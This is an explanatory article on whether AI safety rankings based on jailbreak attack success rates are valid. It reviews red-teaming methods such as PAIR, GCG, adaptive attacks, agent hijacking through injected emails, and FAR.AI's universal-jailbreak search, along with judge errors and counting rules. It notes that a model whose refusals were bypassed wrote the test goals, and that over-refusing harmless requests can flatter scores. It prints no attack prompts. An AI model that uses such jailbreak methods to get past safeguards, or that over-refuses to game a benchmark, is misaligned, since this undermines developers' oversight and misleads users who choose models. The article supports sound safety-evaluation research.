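# Are safety rankings of AI models valid when the attacks depend on the model that writes them?

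## How a model is scored for safety under attack

AI developers train their language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or a chemical weapon. Users can often get past a refusal by rewording the request or asking several times, and a prompt that does so is usually called a jailbreak. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find such weaknesses. It traditionally produced descriptions of individual faults. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teams increasingly report numbers as well, especially the attack success rate, and that researchers routinely treat a lower rate as evidence of a safer model. A safety ranking orders models by these rates.

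Public rankings of this kind are recent. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, tested 24 prominent models on the same five benchmarks because developers who published safety results at all had mostly chosen their own narrow sets of tests. By the end of 2026 there were several rankings, including the one in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and the index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). Two days later, the testing company Arena ranked 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone may download) on how often they carried out dangerous requests when working as agents with software tools. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the results in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026).

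### From a request to a rank

Suppose that every developer has forbidden its model to answer the request "Write out the bakery's secret bread recipe." The recipe stands in for the malware, scams and weapons in real benchmarks. The request is called the attacker goal, which means the harmful request that an attack tries to get the model to answer. A test uses many goals. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common collections typically contain 100 to 500. According to 凤凰网, Arena picked 735 conversations out of 180,000 between real users and AI systems. Each of the 735 was a request about cyberattacks, fraud or invasions of privacy that a model ought to refuse.

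The recipe request goes to a generator, the model or person that writes the attack prompts. The security company Gray Swan uses people as generators and pays prizes to those who break models in public competitions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 competitors and 5.7 million attempts, and 1,179 of the competitors broke a model at least once. Many benchmarks instead use a language model, which can do the same work without prizes.

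Whoever writes the prompts follows an attack method, a procedure for turning a goal into attack prompts. Methods differ in how much work they do and in what they need from the target, the model under test. Beyer and colleagues compare two well-known methods, PAIR and GCG. PAIR needs only the target's answers, and for a single goal it makes up to 60 calls each to the target, the generator and the judge. GCG needs the target's internal signals, so testers can run it directly only on models whose parameters they hold. Its default settings take 256,000 forward passes, each of which computes an output from an input, and 500 backward passes, which compute how changes in the input would alter the output. An attack's budget is the limit on the attempts, model calls or money it may use on a target.

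The finished prompt about the bread recipe now goes to the target, which is the model together with its safeguards. These can include filters that check the prompt before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user, and not all testers leave them on. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, reasoning that a motivated attacker would encounter them in that form. Microsoft turns off its own guardrails when it runs harmful requests for the leaderboard in Foundry, its model catalogue. A model can therefore be tested with safeguards for one ranking and without them for another, yet appear under the same name in both.

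The target model may refuse, comply, or do something in between, such as giving a vague answer. A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule, a classifier or another language model, and it can make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues write the judge as a function J(R; P), which returns 1 if the response R achieves the goal P and 0 if it doesn't. Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, grades more finely. Several judges answer a list of questions about each response, and the harm score is the percentage of questions to which the majority answers yes. Agents are harder to judge because they act as well as talk. In Arena's test, 凤凰网 reports, the model refused only after taking an action in 29.5% of cases.

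The last choice is the counting rule. If the generator tries five times to get the recipe and the judge records one success, testers can count a fifth of a success for that goal or a whole one. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacker goals on which the judge records a success. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name misleads, since the rate usually counts goals and not attacks. Take n goals and K attempts at each, and let x(i,k) equal 1 when the judge records a success on attempt k at goal i, and 0 otherwise. When a single success is enough to count the goal,

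ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₖ x(i,k).

With K = 1, this is the share of single attempts that worked. Arena ran every request five times on every model. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once in five runs for 28.8% of requests. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the model. When a provider's filter blocks an attack before the model can respond, Scale Labs gives the prompt a harm score of zero, so a filter that blocks readily improves a model's result.

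The ranking lists the targets from lowest ASR to highest. The attacker goals, generator, attack method, judge and counting rule make up the pipeline, which can differ even between evaluations that use the same benchmark. HarmBench, for example, is a widely used collection of harmful requests. According to AIMS's *HarmBench* page, the original evaluation combines these requests with 16 attack methods and uses a classifier built on Llama 2 as the judge, whereas Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends each request directly and uses its own classifier. Microsoft also sends the requests directly, but still publishes the result as an attack success rate. A model that refuses plain harmful requests will do well on both direct versions, regardless of how it responds to cleverer ones.

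### Static, transfer and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance and not adjusted to the target's answers, so all targets receive the same words about the bread recipe. When a language model writes those words, they still depend on its skills and refusals. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports different success rates on the same tasks when different generators write the attacks. Safety training accounts for part of such differences. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), some safety-trained generators refused the work or censored themselves, but models without those inhibitions also attacked poorly until they had learned how. A generator that refuses to write about recipes but writes freely about locks will produce a test that is weak on recipes. If one target's defences are poor on recipes and another's are poor on locks, the test will make the first target look safer than it is, even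 though both received identical prompts.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack method as a process that takes in a model L₀, a set of goals D₀ and a judge J₀, and produces a set of ways to transform a request. They call the attack direct if L₀ is the target, and a transfer attack if it is developed on L₀ and then used on a different model. The attack depends on L₀ because the attacker keeps only what works on L₀ during development, so the surviving prompts fit that model's weaknesses. The test is therefore harder for a target that shares those weaknesses than for one that has different ones. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rests on a similar expectation that the model a generator attacks during its training will affect how well its attacks transfer to other targets.

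The same prompt can be both static and transferred. Contestants in Gray Swan's competitions revise their attacks in response to the models in the competition. The company draws on those attacks for its benchmarks. When it runs them unchanged on a later release, it tests the new model with prompts that people developed against older models.

An adaptive attack is revised using the target's answers or internal signals. The generator sends a harmful request, uses any refusal to rewrite the prompt, and tries again until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Two targets that refuse in different ways will therefore receive different prompts from the second attempt onwards, even if the procedure and the budget are the same for both.

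Testers can also make fixed attacks depend on the target by choosing among them for each model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares a Chinese open-weight model with American and Chinese rivals. One part tests hijacking, in which text in an email, a calendar entry or a document diverts an agent from its user's task. CAISI started with 31 public attacks. For each combination of model, malicious task and route of attack, it found the most effective attack on a set of development scenarios, then measured that attack's success rate on separate test scenarios. The attacks themselves were fixed, but two models could be tested with different ones. CAISI also ran an automated system five times per model to search for attacks tailored to that model.

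No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2, so the public attacks alone could not show that any other model was more robust. Under the tailored attacks, it held out for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The two tests are only loosely comparable, because the public attacks covered four malicious tasks and three routes, while the tailored attacks covered only one task and one route.

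### Level effects and order effects

Suppose a weak generator writes the attacks, and the judge records a success on 10% of the goals for model A and 20% for model B, so A looks safer. The testers then switch to a stronger generator and change nothing else. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Pipeline | ASR of A | ASR of B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generator | 10% | 20% | A |
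| Stronger generator, level effect | 30% | 40% | A |
| Stronger generator, order effect | 40% | 30% | B |

A change in the pipeline is a level effect if it raises or lowers all targets' scores alike, and an order effect if it alters which target looks safer. A ranking of two models depends only on the sign of the difference between their rates. If model A's rate is 10 points below model B's, a level effect that adds 20 points to both leaves the difference unchanged, while an order effect that puts A 10 points above B reverses the ranking. Unequal rises also preserve the ranking as long as neither model overtakes the other.

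A more skilled generator produces an order effect only if the new pipeline suits one target's weaknesses better than the other's. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG. It also resisted other methods with the same kind of objective fairly well, but it remained susceptible to PAIR. A ranking based on GCG would therefore overstate R2D2's safety relative to a model without that training. Switching to PAIR could drop R2D2 below that model, depending on how well it resists PAIR. Beyer and colleagues also note that many attack methods need the target's reply to take one set form, so a model that naturally replies in a different form looks more robust than it is, even without special training.

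Whether a level effect or an order effect matters depends on how the reader uses the ranking. Microsoft tells customers they can look for the model with the lowest ASR at a given level of quality, or for the best-performing model that meets a safety threshold. A level effect is serious for a customer with a threshold of 15%. In the table, A meets that threshold under the weak generator and fails it under the stronger one, though it ranks ahead of B under both. A customer who just wants the safer of the two models would choose A in either case, and only an order effect would lead that customer to choose the wrong model.

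Buyers use rankings to choose between models, and Artificial Analysis built its index to help them. Developers use success rates to find out whether a new defence works and how their model compares with others. If the ranking is wrong, they may reward a defence that works only against attacks written by one model. Governments use such comparisons to warn about particular products. In September 2025, NIST reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under one common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models.

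Only an enormous order effect could reverse a gap of 86 points, but other gaps are much smaller. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against biological misuse, two models that OpenAI released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 2.9% and 3.3%, and a small change in the pipeline could swap them. A single run of a benchmark therefore cannot show whether a ranking is valid, because that depends on whether the models would stay in the same order if the testers changed the generator, the attack method, the judge or the number of attempts.

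## The case that most attack success rates cannot be compared

In Gray Swan's test of 54 models' safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attack attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that differences like this often don't show that one model is safer than another, because the two rates can measure different things or measure the same thing badly. All six researchers work at Microsoft, which publishes its own ranking by attack success rate.

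### From survival rates to success rates

Their argument starts with a clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new drug and follow them for three years. In the standard group 40% survive, and in the drug group 65%. The claim that a larger share of the trial's patients survived on the drug is descriptive, and these two rates are enough to establish it. The claim that the drug would also save more patients outside the trial is inferential, and for this claim the two rates are only estimates. The estimands, or the quantities being estimated, are the survival rates that each treatment would produce in the whole patient population. The claim that the drug is better is evaluative. It also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure of a better drug, since patients might care about side effects or price.

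A safety ranking follows the same steps. Testers find that attacks succeeded less often against model A than against model B. They infer that this would hold for other attacks of the same sort, and readers conclude that A is safer. A model can also lower its ASR by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones, which is the counterpart of a side effect. The Artificial Analysis index is meant to measure how well a model balances resisting attacks with answering harmless requests, and it combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test. That index and a plain ASR could rank the same two models in opposite orders and both be correct, because they use different definitions of safety.

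Suppose the researchers compare two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment. Some patients die in the third year whatever they take, so the comparison favours the drug. Enrolling more patients would make both estimates more precise, but they would still measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that no reasonable medical study would make this mistake, but they find that it is common in comparisons of attack success rates.

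### The two conditions

To state exactly what an ASR estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues adapt the threat model, a description of an attacker that computer security specialists use. Their version has three parts:

- The success criteria, s, determine which responses really are harmful. For a response R to a goal P, s(R; P) equals 1 if the response is a violation and 0 if it isn't. One can think of s as an expert's ruling on whether the response broke the developer's policy. Testers rarely have such rulings, so they use a judge as an imperfect substitute.
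- The goal distribution, 𝒟, describes the harmful requests that the test is about. The goals in a benchmark are meant to be a sample of it.
- The conditions, 𝒞, cover what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has and what limits apply.

If an attack makes one attempt per goal and τ stands for the way it rewrites the request, the estimand for a target L is

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from 𝒟.

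α is the probability that the attack gets a truly harmful response from the target on a goal drawn at random from the distribution. The ASR estimates α using a finite list of goals and a fallible judge.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing their estimands, the quantities they are meant to measure, would be good evidence for the claim. The second, measurement validity, requires each ASR to measure its estimand accurately. Testers could meet the second condition but not the first by defining a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus". They could measure this almost perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

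Studies can report different quantities under the name "attack success rate". The quantity depends on how many attempts are allowed per goal, whether each goal can have its own attack or one attack must work on all of them, and whether the attacker developed the attack on the same goals that later score it. Comparisons between risk areas have a similar problem. If a model fails more often on adult content than on hate speech, the adult-content goals may have been easier for the attacker. The comparison would make sense if both sets of goals came from what users actually ask, because the rates would then describe the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

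Readers often cannot check whether attack success rates are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues frequently found ambiguous definitions of the rate in the studies they reviewed, and the accompanying code often left out the calculation. Researchers can seldom fix a comparison afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail.

Using the same procedure does not guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in the old and new versions. A fair comparison may even need different procedures. For example, a test of toxic speech for a system used across Canada needs one definition of toxicity but separate prompts in English and French.

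### Where the generator enters

Chouldechova and colleagues write an attack method as

𝒯 : (L₀, D₀, J₀) → {τ₁, …, τ_K}.

L₀ is again the model on which the attacker develops the attack, which may or may not be the target. The goals D₀ and judge J₀ may differ from those used later for scoring. The notation has no separate symbol for the generator, which is L₀ if it develops prompts by trying them on itself. If it tries them on another model, that model is L₀ and the generator is part of the procedure 𝒯. In both cases the estimand α depends on the generator, because α is the probability that a particular method succeeds against a particular target.

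When a generator revises its prompts after each target's refusals, L₀ is a different model in every row of the ranking, and the prompts differ too. The estimands can still be comparable, because each is the probability that an attacker who practises on a model will break that same model. When the generator instead prepares all its prompts on one outside model, each rate estimates how often attacks prepared on that model will break the target. This definition is also consistent, but it is narrower, and it describes a real danger only if real attackers would prepare their attacks that way.

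Attack success rates cannot be coherently compared if some models in a ranking are attacked with prompts optimized on them and others with prompts optimized on a different model. This happens when testers run GCG directly on open-weight models but have to attack closed models with prompts built elsewhere. The closed models would then look safer partly because the prompts were not optimized on them. A column headed "attack success rate" would not show this difference, even if testers used the same goals, judge and number of attempts for every model.

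### Attacker goals that are not harmful

An ASR can also be invalid because models comply with some forbidden requests without any attack. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, using 160 goals that they wrote from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, ten for each of 16 forbidden categories. They also measured a baseline ASR by sending each goal once with no attack. The baseline ran from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, and in some categories it reached 0.8 to 0.94.

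Either the models were very unsafe or many of the goals were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the goals and found several that no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid, such as getting tips on using adult dating apps or learning how adult website subscriptions work. They then checked the ten goals about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one goal, would clearly not have broken it for two, and was borderline for the other seven. Many of the ten were questions about whether the model could do something forbidden, not requests to do it. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation.

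Chu and colleagues reported that political activities had the highest attack success rate of any category, over 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited them. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading. They give individual verdicts on only ten of the 160 goals, so it remains unknown how many of the 160 are harmless, but those ten are enough to undermine Chu and colleagues' conclusion about political activities.

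Every model in a ranking receives the same harmless goals, so one might expect them to raise all the scores alike. They can also reverse the order. Suppose that 30 of a benchmark's 100 goals are harmless and that the judge counts every answer as a success:

| Target | Harmless goals answered (of 30) | Harmful goals answered (of 70) | ASR | Rate on harmful goals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 7 | 37% | 10% |
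| B | 10 | 21 | 31% | 30% |

Model B ranks as safer because it refuses most of the harmless questions, although it answers three times as many of the harmful ones.

### Noise and bias along the pipeline

Beyer and colleagues reached a similar view in March 2025 after examining the pipeline's three stages, which are datasets, attack algorithms and evaluation. They discuss random noise as well as bias, and much of the noise comes from the datasets. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 goals, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many studies use even fewer goals to save computing time, sometimes only 40 or 50, and often don't explain their selection. Most goals are short, repetitively worded English requests in a single message. Some are ambiguous, such as questions about drugs that are illegal only in certain countries. A developer that chooses to allow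 answers to these gets a worse score, so Beyer and colleagues recommend using only goals that most developers would forbid.

At the algorithm stage, small technical choices can matter as much as the model's training. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with different message formatting, numerical precision and filters for unusable prompts, all in configurations that a careful researcher might choose. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system message (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) and was 47% without one. Against Llama 2, the ASR was 91% when the code correctly handled one invisible space character at the start of the model's replies, and 63% when it didn't. Mistakes like this are hard to notice because they make the model look safer without producing an error message.

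Beyer and colleagues measured how likely each model was to begin its reply to a harmless request with the usual opening, to gauge the bias of attacks that need a reply in one set form. The likelihood varied widely between models and was extremely low for many versions with extra safety training. They suspect that the safety training used examples with similar openings. If so, part of those models' apparent robustness is like R2D2's resistance to GCG and might not hold against an attack such as PAIR.

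To study the evaluation stage, Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, from the HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks. They ran ten attack methods against 25 models on 300 goals and had both judges score 5,269,564 responses. The StrongREJECT judge was stricter and gave lower success rates throughout. The gap between the judges varied by up to 24 percentage points across models, even among models derived from the same original, Mistral 7B, so the choice of judge affects comparisons between models as well as the overall level of the rates. Beyer and colleagues had no human verdicts on these responses, so they could not tell which judge was wrong, only that at least one must be.

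Beyer and colleagues did have human verdicts for a smaller comparison, in which OpenAI researchers tested the company's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT goals. According to the automated judge, o1 behaved safely on about 87.5% of them and Claude on 78.9%. (Beyer and colleagues estimated these figures by counting pixels in a chart.) If the two models were equally robust, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Human graders put the figures at 92% and 90%, a gap that would arise by chance 38% of the time. The automated judge had understated Claude's safety by about 11 points and o1's by 4.5.

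The automated judge therefore treated the two models differently, which exaggerated the gap between them but did not change their order, since o1 came first both times. The significance test treats the two sets of results as independent, even though both models were tested on the same goals. A test that compared the models goal by goal might have found even the small gap significant.

Beyer and colleagues recommend larger datasets, common settings, equal budgets, several judges and a manual check of perhaps 100 responses for each new attack or defence. Chouldechova and colleagues agree about checking the judge but are less confident in common settings. HarmBench found that the ASR falls as the target's responses get longer, and recommended giving every response the same length. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. It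 is more likely that the judge makes different errors on long answers, which a fixed length would hide rather than fix. Even a fully standardised test can mislead if its judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another.

### Uses of an attack that need no comparison

Red teaming is still a valid way to find faults, even when its success rates cannot be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much of it as a kind of existence proof, in which one successful attack establishes that a model can fail in a certain way. This requires no goal distribution or success rate. Red teams also discover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

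Beyer and colleagues also defend the use of imperfect numbers. They argue that a small dataset is enough when the effect is large, and cite a study in which attacks adapted to each model reached very high success rates on only 50 goals. They accept that automated judges are flawed, but say no other approach is practical at scale. They also point out that research on image generation advanced quickly even though its standard metrics were biased and often disagreed with human perception. This last argument supports research better than it supports rankings, because a field can correct its mistakes over several years, but a customer who picks the wrong model has to use it in the meantime.

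A single finding does not establish how serious the fault is. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to such findings but dispute their severity. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a common severity scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades a jailbreak by its scope, how easy it is to deploy and the capabilities the attacker gains. It is modelled on CVSS, which security specialists use to rate software flaws.

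An earlier draft scale from Anthropic, for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, is one example of such grading. Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily attackers could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0, whatever its other scores.

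Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak with the same output would be level 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Each would count as one success in an attack success rate.

Severity grades include information that success rates leave out, but they do not rank models. Each grade describes one jailbreak, and the number of jailbreaks known for a model depends partly on how hard people have looked. A model with one critical jailbreak might be safer or less safe than a model with ten minor ones.

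### Unsupported rankings and wrong rankings

Chouldechova and colleagues present their two conditions as jointly sufficient for a meaningful comparison. If either condition fails, the reason to believe the ranking is gone. But a ranking made with a poor judge and mismatched attacks can still have the models in the right order, just as a badly designed trial can favour the better drug. To show that the ranking is wrong, someone would have to measure the models properly and find a different order.

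Elsewhere in the paper they make a stronger claim, that a meaningful comparison requires comparable estimands. Their own medical example suggests that this is too strict. With the mismatch reversed, 65% of patients on the new drug would be alive after three years and only 40% of those on the standard treatment after two. The estimands still differ, but survival can only fall with time, so the standard treatment's three-year rate is at most 40%. The new drug therefore has the higher survival rate even though the mismatch works against it.

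Some safety tests allow the same reasoning. Suppose testers make up to 60 attempts at each goal against model A, starting with the plain request, and count the goal as a success if any attempt works. They send model B only the plain request, once. With the same goals and judge, the attack success rate is 10% for A and 20% for B. A can have answered at most 10% of the plain requests, so it resisted them better than B did. If the rates were 20% for A and 10% for B, the result would not show which was safer. Readers can therefore sometimes use a mismatched comparison if the testers have described their methods well enough to show which model faced the stronger attack.

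Chouldechova and colleagues also do not count how many published comparisons fail. They say that failures are common and support this with detailed examples from well-known studies. Several of those examples compare attack methods, including one in which a method given 392 tries per goal beat a method given one try. A single tester ranking models avoids many such mismatches by normally using the same goals, judge and counting rule for every model. However, the judge can still make more errors on some models than on others, and attacks from the same generator can still suit some models better than others.

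## The case for giving every model the same attacks

Suppose testers write 200 attack prompts, choose a judge and decide to try each prompt once, before testing any of the models they want to rank. Then 20 of the prompts succeed against model A and 32 against model B. The gap can't come from extra effort in writing the attacks on B or from extra attempts, because both models got the same prompts once each. If the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers, the difference comes from the models or from chance.

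An adaptive test cannot support this argument. When a generator rewrites its prompts after each refusal, model A may score better because it is safer or because the generator happened to write weaker prompts against it. The scores would look the same in both cases.

Identical prompts also make it easier to rule out chance as the explanation for a gap. If the two sets of results were separate samples, a gap as large as 20 against 32 would arise about 7% of the time between equally safe models. But testers can compare the models prompt by prompt. Suppose 18 prompts broke both models, 2 broke only A and 14 broke only B. Equally safe models should split the 16 prompts that broke only one model about evenly, and would produce a split as uneven as 2 to 14 only 0.4% of the time. An adaptive test can still pair results by goal, but the two results in each pair come from different prompts.

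A static test is also easy to extend. To add a new model, testers send it the old prompts and keep the earlier results.

### The first shared tests

When researchers began to standardise safety tests in 2024, the main problem was that few people ran the same ones. Kaiyom and colleagues cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used in evaluating leading models by March 2024. Tests by outsiders could be just as hard to compare. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, had published results for five models without naming them. HELM Safety's shared benchmarks were meant to address both problems.

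JailbreakBench, which Patrick Chao and colleagues released earlier that year, fixed a list of 100 harmful requests, a judge and rules for attackers. It also published successful attack prompts so that other researchers could rerun them. It was mainly meant to compare attacks and defences on a few models, but the same method is suitable for ranking models.

### How FAR.AI built its test

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 applies this method to some of the most dangerous requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers reached all four through the developers' own services, with their safeguards in place.

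Timm and colleagues use only static attacks. They leave out adaptive ones because of their cost, not because they consider them unfair. An adaptive method has to search against the live target, which would be feasible for a handful of prompts but not for 1,500 attacks on hundreds of goals. They acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress.

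Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums, and adapted them because developers patch well-known prompts. Each attack, or variant, combines several building blocks. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team tested two samples. They chose 1,000 variants at random. One experienced red-teamer chose another 500, using combinations that tend to work in practice but without tuning them to any model.

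Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to specify what a success rate estimates. Unlike most safety tests, the random sample allows an exact answer. Its success rate estimates the chance that a combination drawn by a stated procedure from a known list will break the model. The 500 expert choices were not sampled from a defined population, and a different expert might have chosen differently.

There are 360 attacker goals, with 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are requests for technical information that is harmful whatever the stated purpose, and the other half have an explicitly stated harmful purpose. The team wrote most of the goals with a copy of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro whose refusals they had bypassed. Outside experts then reviewed the technical half.

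Timm and colleagues also checked whether models would answer these goals without any attack. They sent each goal to each model ten times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 goals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Harmless goals can therefore explain very little of the attacks' success, unlike in Chu and colleagues' study.

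Running every variant on every goal against all four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the team screened the variants in three stages:

1. They tried every variant on 8 goals in each area. A variant went forward for a particular model and area if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new goals in that area, where they had to succeed on at least 12.
3. They ran the remaining variants on all 72 goals. A variant that worked on at least 54 of them, or 75%, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area.

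The early stages should discard few good attacks, because a variant that works on 75% of goals would fail the first stage by chance only about 3% of the time. The judge is a larger source of missed attacks. It is a smaller OpenAI model that scores each answer in three ways, and in a check against human labels it missed roughly a quarter of the successes.

The 75% threshold makes the final count different from an ASR. If every variant worked on 70% of the goals for a model, it would have no universal jailbreaks, the same count as a model that refused everything. Timm and colleagues also report average success rates, which would distinguish these two models.

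### What the test found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

This table counts a variant once even if it is universal in several areas. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between Grok and Gemini. With 95% confidence, the random procedure would yield 50 to 80 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 variants for Grok and 11 to 28 for Gemini.

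Switching from random to expert choice raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. But the ranking did not change, since Gemini had the lower share both times.

The test conditions were not quite identical, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes them that way. The team ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning setting, but ran the first stage for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put the two models that did best at a disadvantage and cannot explain their lead.

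The average cost in the table is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that testing the same 1,000 variants cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The cost of an attempt depends on how much text it involves and what the developer charges for it. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini, but the average cost was 4.8 times as high for Gemini, partly because of prices. Since a developer could make its model look more secure on this measure by charging more, the counts are a better guide to the models' safety. The dollar figures are useful for estimating what an attacker would have to spend.

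Real attackers may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who stops at the first success. This attacker screens each variant on 8 goals and tests the promising ones on about 100. In simplified notation,

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × r.

Here c is the average price of an attempt, s is the share of variants that pass the screen, N is the number of variants and W is the number expected to pass both steps. The factor r raises the cost when the successful variants are close copies, because they count as fewer separate weaknesses. By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

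Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs with different screening sizes and thresholds. Grok remained the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest at every setting. These checks change only how cost is calculated from the results, so they cannot show whether the order would hold with a different set of attacks or a different judge.

### Agreement between the random and expert searches

Timm and colleagues have some evidence about the choice of attacks, because they can compare where random and expert choice succeeded. They looked at the average success rate under each in the ten combinations of two models (Grok and Gemini) and five areas. Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.93, on a scale where 1 means the two orderings are identical, around 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

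The red-teamer therefore broke the models far more often than random search did, but mostly in the same weak places. Timm and colleagues conclude that expert choice made the attacks more effective but did not uncover different kinds of weakness. This supports the ranking, since it suggests that a tester who combined the building blocks differently would find much the same pattern. However, both searches used the same 67 building blocks, goals and judge, so a bias in any of these would affect both.

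The correlation is also weaker evidence about the order of the models than it appears. For ten items it equals 1 − 6D/990, where D is the sum of the squared changes in rank. If Grok and Gemini held neighbouring ranks in each area and swapped places in all five when the expert took over, each of the ten combinations would move by one place, D would be 10, and the correlation would be 0.94. A correlation of 0.93 could therefore arise even if the two models had changed places in every area, because most of the agreement would come from differences between areas. The counts of universal jailbreaks are better evidence that the order held, because Grok had more under both searches.

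### Why two zeros cannot be ranked

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero, but they may not be equally safe. If 1,000 random draws produce no success, the true success rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. One model might have one universal jailbreak per 1,000 combinations and the other one per million, and 1,000 draws could easily include none for either.

The cost of more than $14,000 doesn't distinguish them, because Timm and colleagues calculated it from the upper limit on the success rate. It therefore depends on how much they tested rather than on anything they observed in the model. They report the same figure, $14,200, for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search also found nothing.

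The test also found no universal jailbreaks for the previous versions from both companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so it cannot show whether the newer versions are safer. The test is more informative about Grok. Expert choice found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas it found similar or higher numbers for Grok 4.5. To rank the top models, FAR.AI would need stronger attacks or a much larger sample of the same ones.

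### Where three other public tests get their attacks

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index draws on public evaluations and the company's own adversarial test, which uses common attack techniques. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and omits matters of judgement such as political bias. This should reduce the number of disputed goals like those Chouldechova and colleagues found in Chu and colleagues' list. The score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones.

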